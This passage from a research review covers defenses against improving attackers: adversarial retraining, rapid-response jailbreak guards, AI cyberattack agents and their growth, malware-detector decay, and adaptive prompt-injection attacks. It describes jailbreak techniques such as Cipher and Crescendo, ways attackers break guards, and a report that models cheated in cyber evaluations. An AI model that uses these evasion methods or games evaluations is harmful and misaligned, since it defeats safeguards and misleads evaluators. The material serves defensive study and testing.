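| The same, with the penalty | 34.92% | 26.86 | 3.35 |
| Fine-tuning on the worst attack for each picture | 36.02% | 26.75 | 8.45 |
| Retraining on a random attack per batch | 30.76% | 13.15 | 13.15 |
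| Retraining on the worst attack for each picture | 37.44% | 61.09 | 61.09 |

The penalised method came within three points of the best retraining in less than half the time. However, fine-tuning on the worst attack for each picture, without any penalty, did slightly better in almost the same total time. The penalised method's main advantage is faster updates, which matter most when the grace period is short. Its last update took 3.35 hours instead of 8.45, and the difference should widen as the number of known attacks grows. Its total time may be overstated, since the paper's appendix gives 11.15 hours for the penalised initial training instead of the 17.17 included here.

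The results are less encouraging for attacks the defender didn't yet know about. After the initial training, the penalised model had a union accuracy of 31.27 per cent against all four attacks, compared with 1.24 per cent without the penalty. The StAdv update then reduced the penalised model's union accuracy to 15.29 per cent, mainly because the model became weaker against ℓ∞. An attacker who already knew about ℓ∞ would have benefited from the defender's update. The 2025 definition of continual adaptive robustness wouldn't count this loss, because the defender hadn't discovered ℓ∞ yet. By the end, union accuracy was less than four percentage points higher than before the first update.

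Retraining did better than fine-tuning on the other two datasets, ImageNette and CIFAR-100, and the penalty generally did not help on CIFAR-100. An attacker who can choose among the four attacks can make even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify more than six in ten images. Against twelve kinds of attack, a model trained with the penalty on ℓ₂ attacks alone had a union accuracy of about 6 per cent.

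*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) addresses forgetting with a model that selects which of its specialised components to combine for each input, so it can learn to resist a new attack without overwriting its defence against an old one. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to update a model when the defender has only a few examples of each new attack, which is closer to the original problem of resilience.

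### Rapid response to jailbreaks

Jailbreaks of language models are hard to describe with a formula such as the ℓ₂ limit, so a defender usually has to learn from examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a company could learn from just one example of each new technique.

One study used six techniques to attack three language models protected by a guard, a separate classifier that reads each prompt and blocks dangerous ones before the main model answers. One technique, Cipher, hides a harmful request in a code. Another, Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and approaches the forbidden subject over several turns.

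For each technique, the defender saw one successful jailbreak and asked another language model to write 1,000 variants aimed at different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. In the most successful of the five methods they tried, the defender then fine-tuned the guard on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.

This reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by 99.6 per cent on average. An attack that had worked half the time would now work about once in 500 attempts. Success rates fell by 93.6 per cent for modified versions that the guard hadn't seen, such as Morse code in place of a simple letter-shifting cipher. Proliferation accounted for much of the improvement. Across the two tests, 12 per cent of attacks succeeded without it, compared with about 1.3 per cent with all 1,000 variants.

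A simpler method, which had a language model write text patterns to block the known jailbreaks, also worked well against the original techniques. It did much worse against the modified ones, as one would expect of patterns based on particular wording.

A guard can stop every jailbreak by blocking every prompt, so Peng and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless prompts from real users. All five methods increased these refusals, but fine-tuning the guard did so only slightly. After training, the researchers adjusted the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They acknowledge that it probably helped that the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. A hospital whose patients ask about overdoses and bleeding might see more false refusals unless it trained the guard on similar questions.

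Proliferation can cause false refusals. In one example, the model was supposed to imitate a jailbreak that asked for bomb-making instructions, but instead wrote a request for help building a community warning signal. A guard that learned to block such prompts would refuse harmless questions.

The modified attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the updated guard and look for what it still missed. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works may be able to exploit it. They also assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it couldn't do so in time to stop the answer. Rapid response therefore suits cases where each success does little damage. A company can block a prompt that produces spam after it has worked a hundred times, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen. (Nor can it send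 the update to people who run their own copy of an open model.)

### Guards that learn after deployment

A company has to notice a new jailbreak before it can respond. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate this step after working with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot. In a preliminary test, LlamaGuard, a widely used guard, blocked 72 per cent of harmful requests written in plain English. When the researchers hid the requests using each of three jailbreak techniques, it blocked 50, 20 and 12 per cent.

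AdaptiveGuard measures how far each prompt's internal representation lies from those of the safe and unsafe prompts it was trained on. If a prompt is too far from both, the system treats it as a possible new attack and adjusts a small part of the guard. In tests it detected 95.5 per cent of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8 per cent of its alarms were correct. It typically needed two update steps to perform best against a new technique. Afterwards it still scored 85 per cent on ordinary prompts by the F1 measure, which falls if a guard misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

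This kind of detection relies on new attacks looking unusual. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found that AdaptiveGuard's detector never triggered on misinformation about territorial sovereignty or physical harm, two new categories of harmful content. The sentences looked ordinary, and only their subject was new. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score for the territorial category was 18.8 per cent.

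Ming and colleagues describe a different system, SESG, which has updated the commercial guard of the security company Sangfor since April 2026. Staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests and published research. A program also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. Once staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. The system checks these and keeps the examples that are difficult for the current guard, along with a sample of the rest. It then trains a new guard.

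The system trains each new version of the guard from the original base model on all the examples kept so far, which largely prevents forgetting. The guard is small enough to retrain in about six hours on eight processors, though this method would be slow for a large model. A new version goes into service only if it scores at least 95 per cent on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. After six updates, the guard's scores on six general safety tests had changed by between −0.2 and +3 points.

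An update with SESG took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples were weak in that language too.

The updates also reduced false refusals where the original guard had been too strict:

| Threat | Guard | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
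| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with gambling | March 2026 | 42.58% | 17.79% |
| Help with gambling | After the update | 98.88% | 1.50% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | March 2026 | 97.38% | 66.87% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | After the update | 97.70% | 1.71% |

The March guard would probably have blocked many nurses who asked a chatbot to play a difficult patient for practice. Most of the improvement seems to come from the harmless examples, which include role-play without a harmful request and questions about avoiding gambling. Training on all 4,000 examples gave similar false-refusal rates (2.01 and 1.40 per cent), so the selection step mainly saves computation.

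Sangfor staff helped write the paper, and most of the tests of new threats used the company's traffic. But the final guard scored between 92 and 97 per cent on three sets of jailbreaks that the team reproduced from other researchers' methods.

The 16 to 24 hours start when staff begin to confirm a threat, as in the 2025 definition of continual adaptive robustness. Ming and colleagues don't report how long attackers had already been using each technique. Staff also need at least 30 examples to start an update, and some of these may come from attacks that succeeded. The researchers keep human confirmation, even though it takes time, because it makes it harder for an attacker to feed the system misleading examples.

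Other systems look for new attacks outside the company's traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers at intervals the user chooses, such as weekly or monthly, and also learns from its own results. It can't learn from published research about techniques that criminals have kept secret. *DARWIN* (2026) develops an automated attacker as well as a guard, which could expose some of those techniques before anyone uses them, if the attacker is good enough to find them.

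## Attackers who use improving AI models

Attackers can use language models as tools as well as attack them. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network can run a model as an agent that looks for flaws, writes programs to exploit them and tries again when one fails. This attacker can become more capable without learning anything new about computers, because developers keep releasing better models. It can also spend more on the model it already has. (Researchers sometimes model the AI system itself as the growing adversary, for example when AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, studies how to control agents that might act against their developers' intentions as their capabilities increase.)

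### Spending before an attack and during it

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with very little computing power. Their attacker has a copy of an open model and eight hours on an H100 (an AI processor), at a cost of less than $36. The attacker can change the model itself or the scaffolding, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, but can't get help from a human expert, a stronger model or any other outside source. This restriction keeps the results useful for questions of legal liability, because outside help would make it harder to tell how much the model contributed to an attack.

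The attacker can divide its compute budget between improving the agent before an attack (adaptation-time compute) and running it during the attack (deployment-time compute). The best division depends on whether the attacker can start again after a failure. A login page that locks an account after five wrong passwords is "stateful", because each attempt changes what the attacker can do next. A stolen file of password hashes is "non-stateful", because the attacker can always return to the same starting point.

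| What the attacker does | When it spends the computing | Possible if it can't start again? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the agent again from the beginning | During the attack | No |
| Has the model rewrite its instructions after each failure | During the attack | No |
| Allows more steps in each run | During the attack | Yes, but the agent can't undo its mistakes |
| Trains the model on its own successful solutions | Before the attack | Yes |
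| Has the model redesign the agent's way of working | Before the attack | Yes |

These methods suit computer attacks because success is easy to recognise. A stolen password either works or it doesn't, so the agent can keep trying without a person to judge the results.

The main test used 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. In each one, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text. An agent based on the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder solved 58 per cent on average when given one attempt of at most 20 steps per puzzle. The eight hours of computing raised that by more than 40 per cent, from about 21 puzzles to about 29. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, which needed only one extra call per attempt.

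Much of this gain came from allowing more attempts. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle in 3 of 12 runs. If an attacker picks k of those runs at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (9 choose k) / (12 choose k).

That is 25 per cent for one run, 75 per cent for four and 98 per cent for eight, so the last four runs add much less than the first four.

An attacker who gets only one try has to improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful solutions to separate practice puzzles. After five passes through these solutions, it also did better on the test puzzles. After ten passes, its solutions became less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. Redesigning the agent's workflow also helped, but results varied a lot between designs. Both methods require a lot of computing, so an attacker with a small budget gains most where it can retry.

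A hospital can limit retries by locking accounts and blocking addresses that send suspicious requests. But the attacker may learn enough about the hospital's systems to build a copy and practise on it, like the intruder who buys a face-recognition system and tests patterned glasses at home.

Spending the same $36 better isn't growth, just as it wasn't for the attacker who rents computers on a fixed budget. An assessment that gave the agent only one attempt therefore underestimated C(t) from the start. The experiment probably understates what $36 could achieve, because real attackers can also use expert advice and search the web. However, it used competition puzzles for students, which are very different from a hospital's network.

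### How quickly the models improve

AISI measures the other route, better models, with a collection of narrow cyber tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out how a program operates. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. This length is the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes when it could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

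In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether these models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

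If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The table applies this to a 16-minute horizon. The doubling times of 4.1 and 5.0 months are the shortest and longest that AISI got by leaving one model at a time out of the February estimate.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 84 minutes |
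| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 2 hours |

A hospital that relies on a one-year-old assessment therefore underestimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete by a factor of 2.8 or 5.9, depending on the trend. Break-ins won't necessarily increase by the same factor. If the easiest way into the hospital's network would take an expert ten hours, growth in the horizon from 16 to 94 minutes might make little difference. But the horizon would grow from 16 minutes to ten hours in about 25 months at that rate, or 42 months at the slower one. An attacker who accepts one success in five would have a shorter wait at either rate.

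### Where the narrow tasks stop being informative

The six longest tasks take experts between eight and twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth in every attempt without the limit. A model that always solves these tasks must have a long time horizon, but these tests can't measure how long.

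The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only a few of the timings were for the six longest tasks, which most influence the latest results. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, which could inflate scores if evaluators didn't notice.

Each task tests one skill in a self-contained set-up. The tasks don't measure whether a model can get through a real network while a security team tries to stop it, or how quickly real attackers exploit newly published flaws. Still, AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software tasks collected by METR, a research non-profit, so the rapid growth is unlikely to be due to AISI's choice of tasks.

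### Larger budgets make the trend steeper

The 2.5 million token limit made models comparable but hid part of the growth. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, had already concluded that evaluators needed larger token budgets for recent models. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14.

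Using twenty times as many tokens thus made the horizon seven times as long. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, better models would take about thirteen months to provide the same increase. The attacker can get it immediately by paying for more tokens, but only if the run has not already reached the limit of what the model can do.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the February trend steepened by the same proportion, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow seventeenfold in a year, though this is only a rough illustration because the February estimate covered different models. The steeper trend shows that each better model makes additional spending more worthwhile for an attacker, so the gains from better models and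 from spending multiply each other.

Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs. On HealthBench, which has health-related tasks without such a check, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. This fits Wei and colleagues' explanation of why repeated attempts help in cyberattacks.

The averages also don't show that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the collection. An attacker who can use only the newest model may therefore lose some capabilities, which breaks the growth condition. Attackers can avoid this loss by keeping a copy of the older model if it is open, but a closed model is available only through its developer, who can withdraw the old version or ban the attacker.

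### A simulated network without a planted way in

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a range modelled on the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its designers secured the network without deliberately leaving a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

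The agent started without login credentials and had to obtain the administrator's password hash for the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models succeeded in every completed run. The number of runs in the table comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

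| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An attacker with $429 could pay for one typical run with GPT-6 Astra or two with GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that succeeds in twelve runs out of twelve may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would get the same result about one time in twenty.

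The test was in several ways easier than attacking a company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A faulty router setting also let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Engadget reported that the NCSC advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

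The jump from no successes to complete success probably exaggerates how much the models improved. Suppose an attack has twenty steps and a single failure ends it. A model that completes each step 80 per cent of the time will finish about 1 per cent of its attacks. If it improves to 99 per cent per step, it will finish about 82 per cent. A hospital could see no successful attacks for years and then several in quick succession, even if attackers had been improving steadily.

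Tests with several levels of difficulty show more gradual improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, labelled "elite". Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty levels are only approximate.

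AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy by then, so the result doesn't give a new doubling time.

### How long attackers wait for the best capabilities

The most capable models are closed, and their developers can monitor customers and block dangerous requests. Attackers who can't get round these controls have to wait for an open model that is as good. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that this wait had shortened. For most of 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on cyber ranges.

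If horizons double every 4.7 months, a delay of four to seven months means that the best open model's horizon is between about a third and just over half of the best closed model's. The delay may have been longer after April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an unusually large advance. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 was significantly less capable than the latest closed models. But only three months had passed since April, so a delay of four to seven months would also explain this result.

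Prices fell too. On tasks that both models solved every time, the closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore attempt about 3,570 such tasks instead of 80, which counts as growth even though its budget is the same. The saving doesn't extend to every kind of attack, because on a simulated company network DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker closed model.

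When the target is a language model, the attacker's success also depends on how capable the target is. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) studied many pairs of models in which one tried to jailbreak the other. More capable models were generally better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

Suppose a hospital introduces a chatbot based on the best closed model of January 2026 and keeps it unchanged for two years. An attacker using open models starts at a disadvantage. If open models also trail closed ones by four to seven months at jailbreaking, the attacker will catch up during the summer and then be ahead for more than a year. The hospital could regain its advantage by moving to a newer model. This timing is approximate because AISI measured the delay on cyber tasks rather than jailbreaks.

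### An arms race between attackers and defenders

Defenders can use improving models too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models what happens when both sides do. It covers banks and other financial firms whose AI agents take actions such as making payments and often share the same underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but wrote the monograph in a personal capacity.

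In the arms race between attacker and defender, each side's capability is a state variable, meaning that it carries over from one period to the next and changes as the two sides respond to each other. The defender can invest in prevention or detection. Prevention lasts, because if a defender such as a bank completely removes an agent's ability to do something catastrophic, no later attacker can use that ability, however capable it becomes. If the bank only makes the action harder, it has to strengthen the barrier as fast as the attacker's capability grows. Detection loses its value over time, so the bank has to repeatedly match the attacker's entire current capability.

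Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the attacker's advantage in causing rare, system-wide disasters builds up over time, and that the faster AI progresses, the more clearly prevention is the only effective defence.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much depends on the difference in durability. Let A be the attacker's capability, g its growth over a year as a fraction of A, and δ the fraction of a defence that wears out in that time. A defender who starts the year level with the attacker must add

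(g + δ) × A

to be level again at the end. Suppose A is 100 and grows by 20 per cent. A barrier that doesn't wear out needs an addition of 20. Detection that wears out completely needs 120, or six times as much.

Now suppose the attacker's capability grows by a factor of 5.9, as the February trend would imply if capability were proportional to the time horizon. The barrier needs 490 more and detection needs 590. The difference is still 100, but prevention now takes 83 per cent as much investment as detection, up from 17 per cent. In this version, faster growth makes a barrier less attractive relative to detection. The claim that faster progress favours prevention must therefore rest on something else, such as complete removal, which needs no upkeep at any rate of growth, or an assumption that detection can't stop the worst attacks at all.

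Nagaraj and Lee do make that assumption for irreversible actions, which they say no review can intercept. Detection then fails even if the attacker never improves. They derive the same result for a single agent long before they introduce an arms race, so this part of their conclusion doesn't depend on the attacker's capabilities growing.

The assumption is reasonable for a payment that becomes final in a fraction of a second. It is less convincing for the theft of a hospital's records at the end of a fifteen-hour intrusion, which is how long a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took on Zero Energy. The theft cannot be undone, but a security team would have hours to notice the earlier steps and disconnect the intruder.

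It is also uncertain how long prevention lasts. A software update can restore a function the bank removed, and staff can reconnect a system because they need it. If barriers lose effectiveness as quickly as detection does, the formula gives no reason to prefer them. Detection may also last longer than assumed in the formula if each new AI model improves the defender's monitoring at little extra cost.

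Complete removal is the strongest case, since it takes an attack out of B(D), the set of attacks that would defeat the defence. The growth of C(t) then doesn't matter for that attack. But the bank has to remove every way of producing the same result. An agent that can't make one large payment might still make a thousand small ones, or use an employee's account. In Zero Energy, two models found a route to the administrator's password hash, although the designers hadn't planted one.

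Nagaraj and Lee recommend that financial firms limit their shared dependence on any single model before problems occur, mainly because one flaw in a shared model can affect many firms at once. This advice would apply even if attackers' capabilities never grew. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting their model to data from real firms for later work. Such data would also have to include what a firm loses by removing a function. For example, a hospital can shut out remote intruders by ending all remote access, but then a specialist at home can't look at an urgent scan.

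## Testing a defence against later and stronger attackers

A hospital can test a defence only against attacks that exist on the day of the test, but it relies on the result for months or years afterwards. Researchers can get some idea of how a defence will age by building one from old data and testing it against attacks that came later. They can also attack a new defence as hard as possible and record how much effort it takes to break.

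### Training on old malware and testing on new

Malware detectors suit the first approach because researchers have large collections of apps with known dates. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained three published detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on the 2015 and 2016 apps.

In earlier tests, researchers had usually ignored the apps' dates. They shuffled the apps, trained a detector on nine-tenths of them, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every app had been used for testing. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a detector tested on an app from 2014 might already have learned from its relatives from 2016, whereas a detector in real use can't learn from future malware.

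The table uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware the detector catches). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | F1, dates shuffled | F1, dates in order | Precision, in order | Recall, in order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Deep-learning detector | Similar to DREBIN | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

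The detectors lost more by missing malware than by raising false alarms. MaMaDroid caught only about one malicious app in five.

Besides putting the dates in order, a fair test must draw the harmless and malicious apps in each test period from the same months. If all the malware is older, a detector can score well by treating any app that uses a recent Android feature as safe.

The share of malware in the test set also has to be realistic. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless apps. With 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 45, for an F1 score of 0.77. With 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, the same detector correctly flags 810 and wrongly flags 5, and its score rises to 0.94. MaMaDroid's developers reported scores of up to 0.99 in a test where 86 per cent of the apps were malware.

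The in-order figures summarise two years of monthly scores in a measure called area under time. If f(k) is the score in month k, and there are N months, then

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2,

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four months has an AUT of 0.6, and so does one that scores 0.6 every month. A hospital that replaces its detector often might prefer the detector that starts at 0.9. This happened in the experiment, where DREBIN did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months and worse over the whole two years.

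Retraining slows the decline, but someone must first label the new apps as malicious or benign. When the researchers labelled the 1 per cent of apps that DREBIN was least sure about each month, a total of 709 over two years, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it to 0.82. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can check about 80 apps a day. At that rate, 709 labels take about nine days and the full set takes about 900, longer than the test period. *DRMD* (2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 new apps a day on Google's store, 125 times what such a company can check. *CITADEL* (2025) criticises existing methods for updating detectors because they implicitly assume a continuous supply of labels and focus on short-term tests.

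### Attackers who change and attackers who grow

A falling score doesn't prove that attackers have become more capable. *DRMD* points out that harmless apps also change, so a detector's score can fall even if malware writers do nothing. A malware writer may also replace one trick with another that they already knew in 2014, which changes the malware the detector must classify without expanding the writer's capability set C(t).

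Retraining can roughly separate the effect of an attack's novelty from the effect of its strength. DREBIN scored 0.91 with the dates shuffled, 0.58 with them in order, and 0.82 with them in order and full monthly retraining. Retraining recovered almost three-quarters of the loss, which suggests that most of the new malware was unfamiliar rather than intrinsically harder to detect. The remaining gap could come from stronger malware, or from apps that appeared before the next monthly update.

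The test may also make attackers look weaker than they were. It includes only released malware, not everything malware writers could have produced, and few of those writers were likely trying to evade these three research detectors.

*CoER* (2026) measured growth more directly for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email. An automated attacker's success rate against the same undefended model rose from 38.80 to 49.55 and then 65.65 per cent over two stages of training. But the attackers' ranking depended on the defender, so an attacker that is stronger against one model may be weaker against another.

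Malware detectors still lose accuracy quickly in current tests. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 classified 92.46 per cent of apps correctly in 2017 but only 61.50 per cent in 2021. The paper's own system, also called Moirae, uses AI agents to run each app and judge its behaviour. Its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent without any training on malware samples. It still missed almost a quarter of the malware from 2021, partly because some malicious apps do nothing suspicious until a particular condition is met. The comparison may also overstate Moirae's advantage. If the general-purpose models behind it were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described malware in the test, which would break the rule about dates.

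*McNdroid* (2026) offers a larger collection for such tests, with 858,859 apps and 1,354 malware families. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original study, found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. A hospital therefore can't assume that a detector that lasted well from 2015 to 2016 will last as well from 2026 to 2027.

### Attacks designed for one defence

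An attacker who knows how a defence works can design attacks specifically for it, and a collection of old attacks can't imitate these. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences for language models against such attackers. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections. Most of their developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, but they had tested with fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks that used little computing power.

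Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence. Their options were three kinds of automated attack, which use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones, and attacks from an online competition with more than 500 people. They allowed a lot of computing because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence, not how much computing it would take. They also checked the successful attacks by hand because automated scoring can be wrong.

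Attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, had let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks but let through 96 per cent of the new ones. The attack success rate against two defences that change the prompt's layout rose from as low as 1 per cent to over 95 per cent. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four separate detectors, still failed 71 per cent of the time. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, and the procedures differed.

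Human competitors did better than automated attacks. On a selected group of cases, one automated attack succeeded in 69 per cent, while the competitors together succeeded in all of them. Their result counts a case as broken if any competitor broke it, so it is weak evidence of what one person could do. It is still the relevant result for a hospital whose chatbot anyone can reach. Nasr and colleagues add that detectors remain useful against unsophisticated attackers.

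### Rules enforced outside the model

All twelve defences depend on a model, or a detector trained like one, to behave correctly when it reads hostile text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) accept that such defences give no guarantee. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, they instead study rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model.

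Suppose a hospital's AI agent reads patients' emails and can send messages. A separate program checks each outgoing message and allows only addresses in the hospital's directory. A planted instruction may cause the agent to try to send a record to a stranger, but the program will block the message. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Developers solved it by fixing the structure of each query before adding the user's text, after better detection of malicious queries had not worked.

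This protection can make an agent less useful. CaMeL, one of these systems, completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The rules also depend on correct labels for what the software should trust, and an attacker can trick a user into pasting the attacker's text into a trusted message.

Narisetty and colleagues tested another system, Progent, with a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack written for Progent succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. But an attacker who knows about Progent can still use the fixed attacks, and so can succeed at least 4.2 per cent of the time. The lower figure therefore shows mainly that the new attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues describe their test as small and say that stronger, optimised attacks remain untested.

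*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a more persistent attacker, an AI program that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds, to test nine set-ups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that did not fail used ordinary code to check the model's answers before the user saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

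### What a failed attack leaves open

The true success rate is probably below 1 in 5,000 for attacks drawn at random from the same source as those 15,000. That estimate doesn't cover next year's attacks, because the attackers will have better models and will know which methods failed.

An evaluator tests a defence D with a set of attacks A, which is only part of today's C(t). If any attack succeeds, C(t) overlaps with B(D), the set of attacks that would defeat D. If every attack fails, the evaluator has shown only that none of the attacks in A belongs to B(D). Nasr and colleagues accept that their own method has this limit, and say that a good evaluation should try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

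A failed attempt therefore means more when the testers are skilled. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how two weeks of concentrated work on its testing agent improved the agent's results on cyber tasks without changing the underlying model. Testers using the earlier version of the agent would have underestimated what the same model could do.

Practical limits weaken many tests further. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker up to ten rounds to improve each attack on an agent that browses the web. The attacker can't carry what it learns from one web page to another, or from one defence to the next. This makes the comparison between defences cleaner, but a real attacker would keep what it had learned.

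### Reading a curve of effort against success

A test is more informative if it reports how the attack success rate changes with the attacker's budget. Let S(b) be the share of attacks that succeed with budget b. S never falls as b rises, because an attacker can leave part of a larger budget unused. A hospital can decide what success rate it will tolerate and find the budget at which S first exceeds that rate.

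Narisetty and colleagues quote success rates for prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63.0 per cent after a hundred. A hospital that tested only one attempt would have badly underestimated the danger. If every target had the same 4.7 per cent chance of being compromised at each attempt, the rate after a hundred attempts would be 99 per cent, not 63 per cent, so some targets must be harder to compromise than others.

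Two simple curves fit these points almost equally well. In one, the success rate rises by about 29 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts. In the other, 37 per cent of targets can never be broken, and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5 per cent chance of success.

| Attempts | Reported | Steady rise | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
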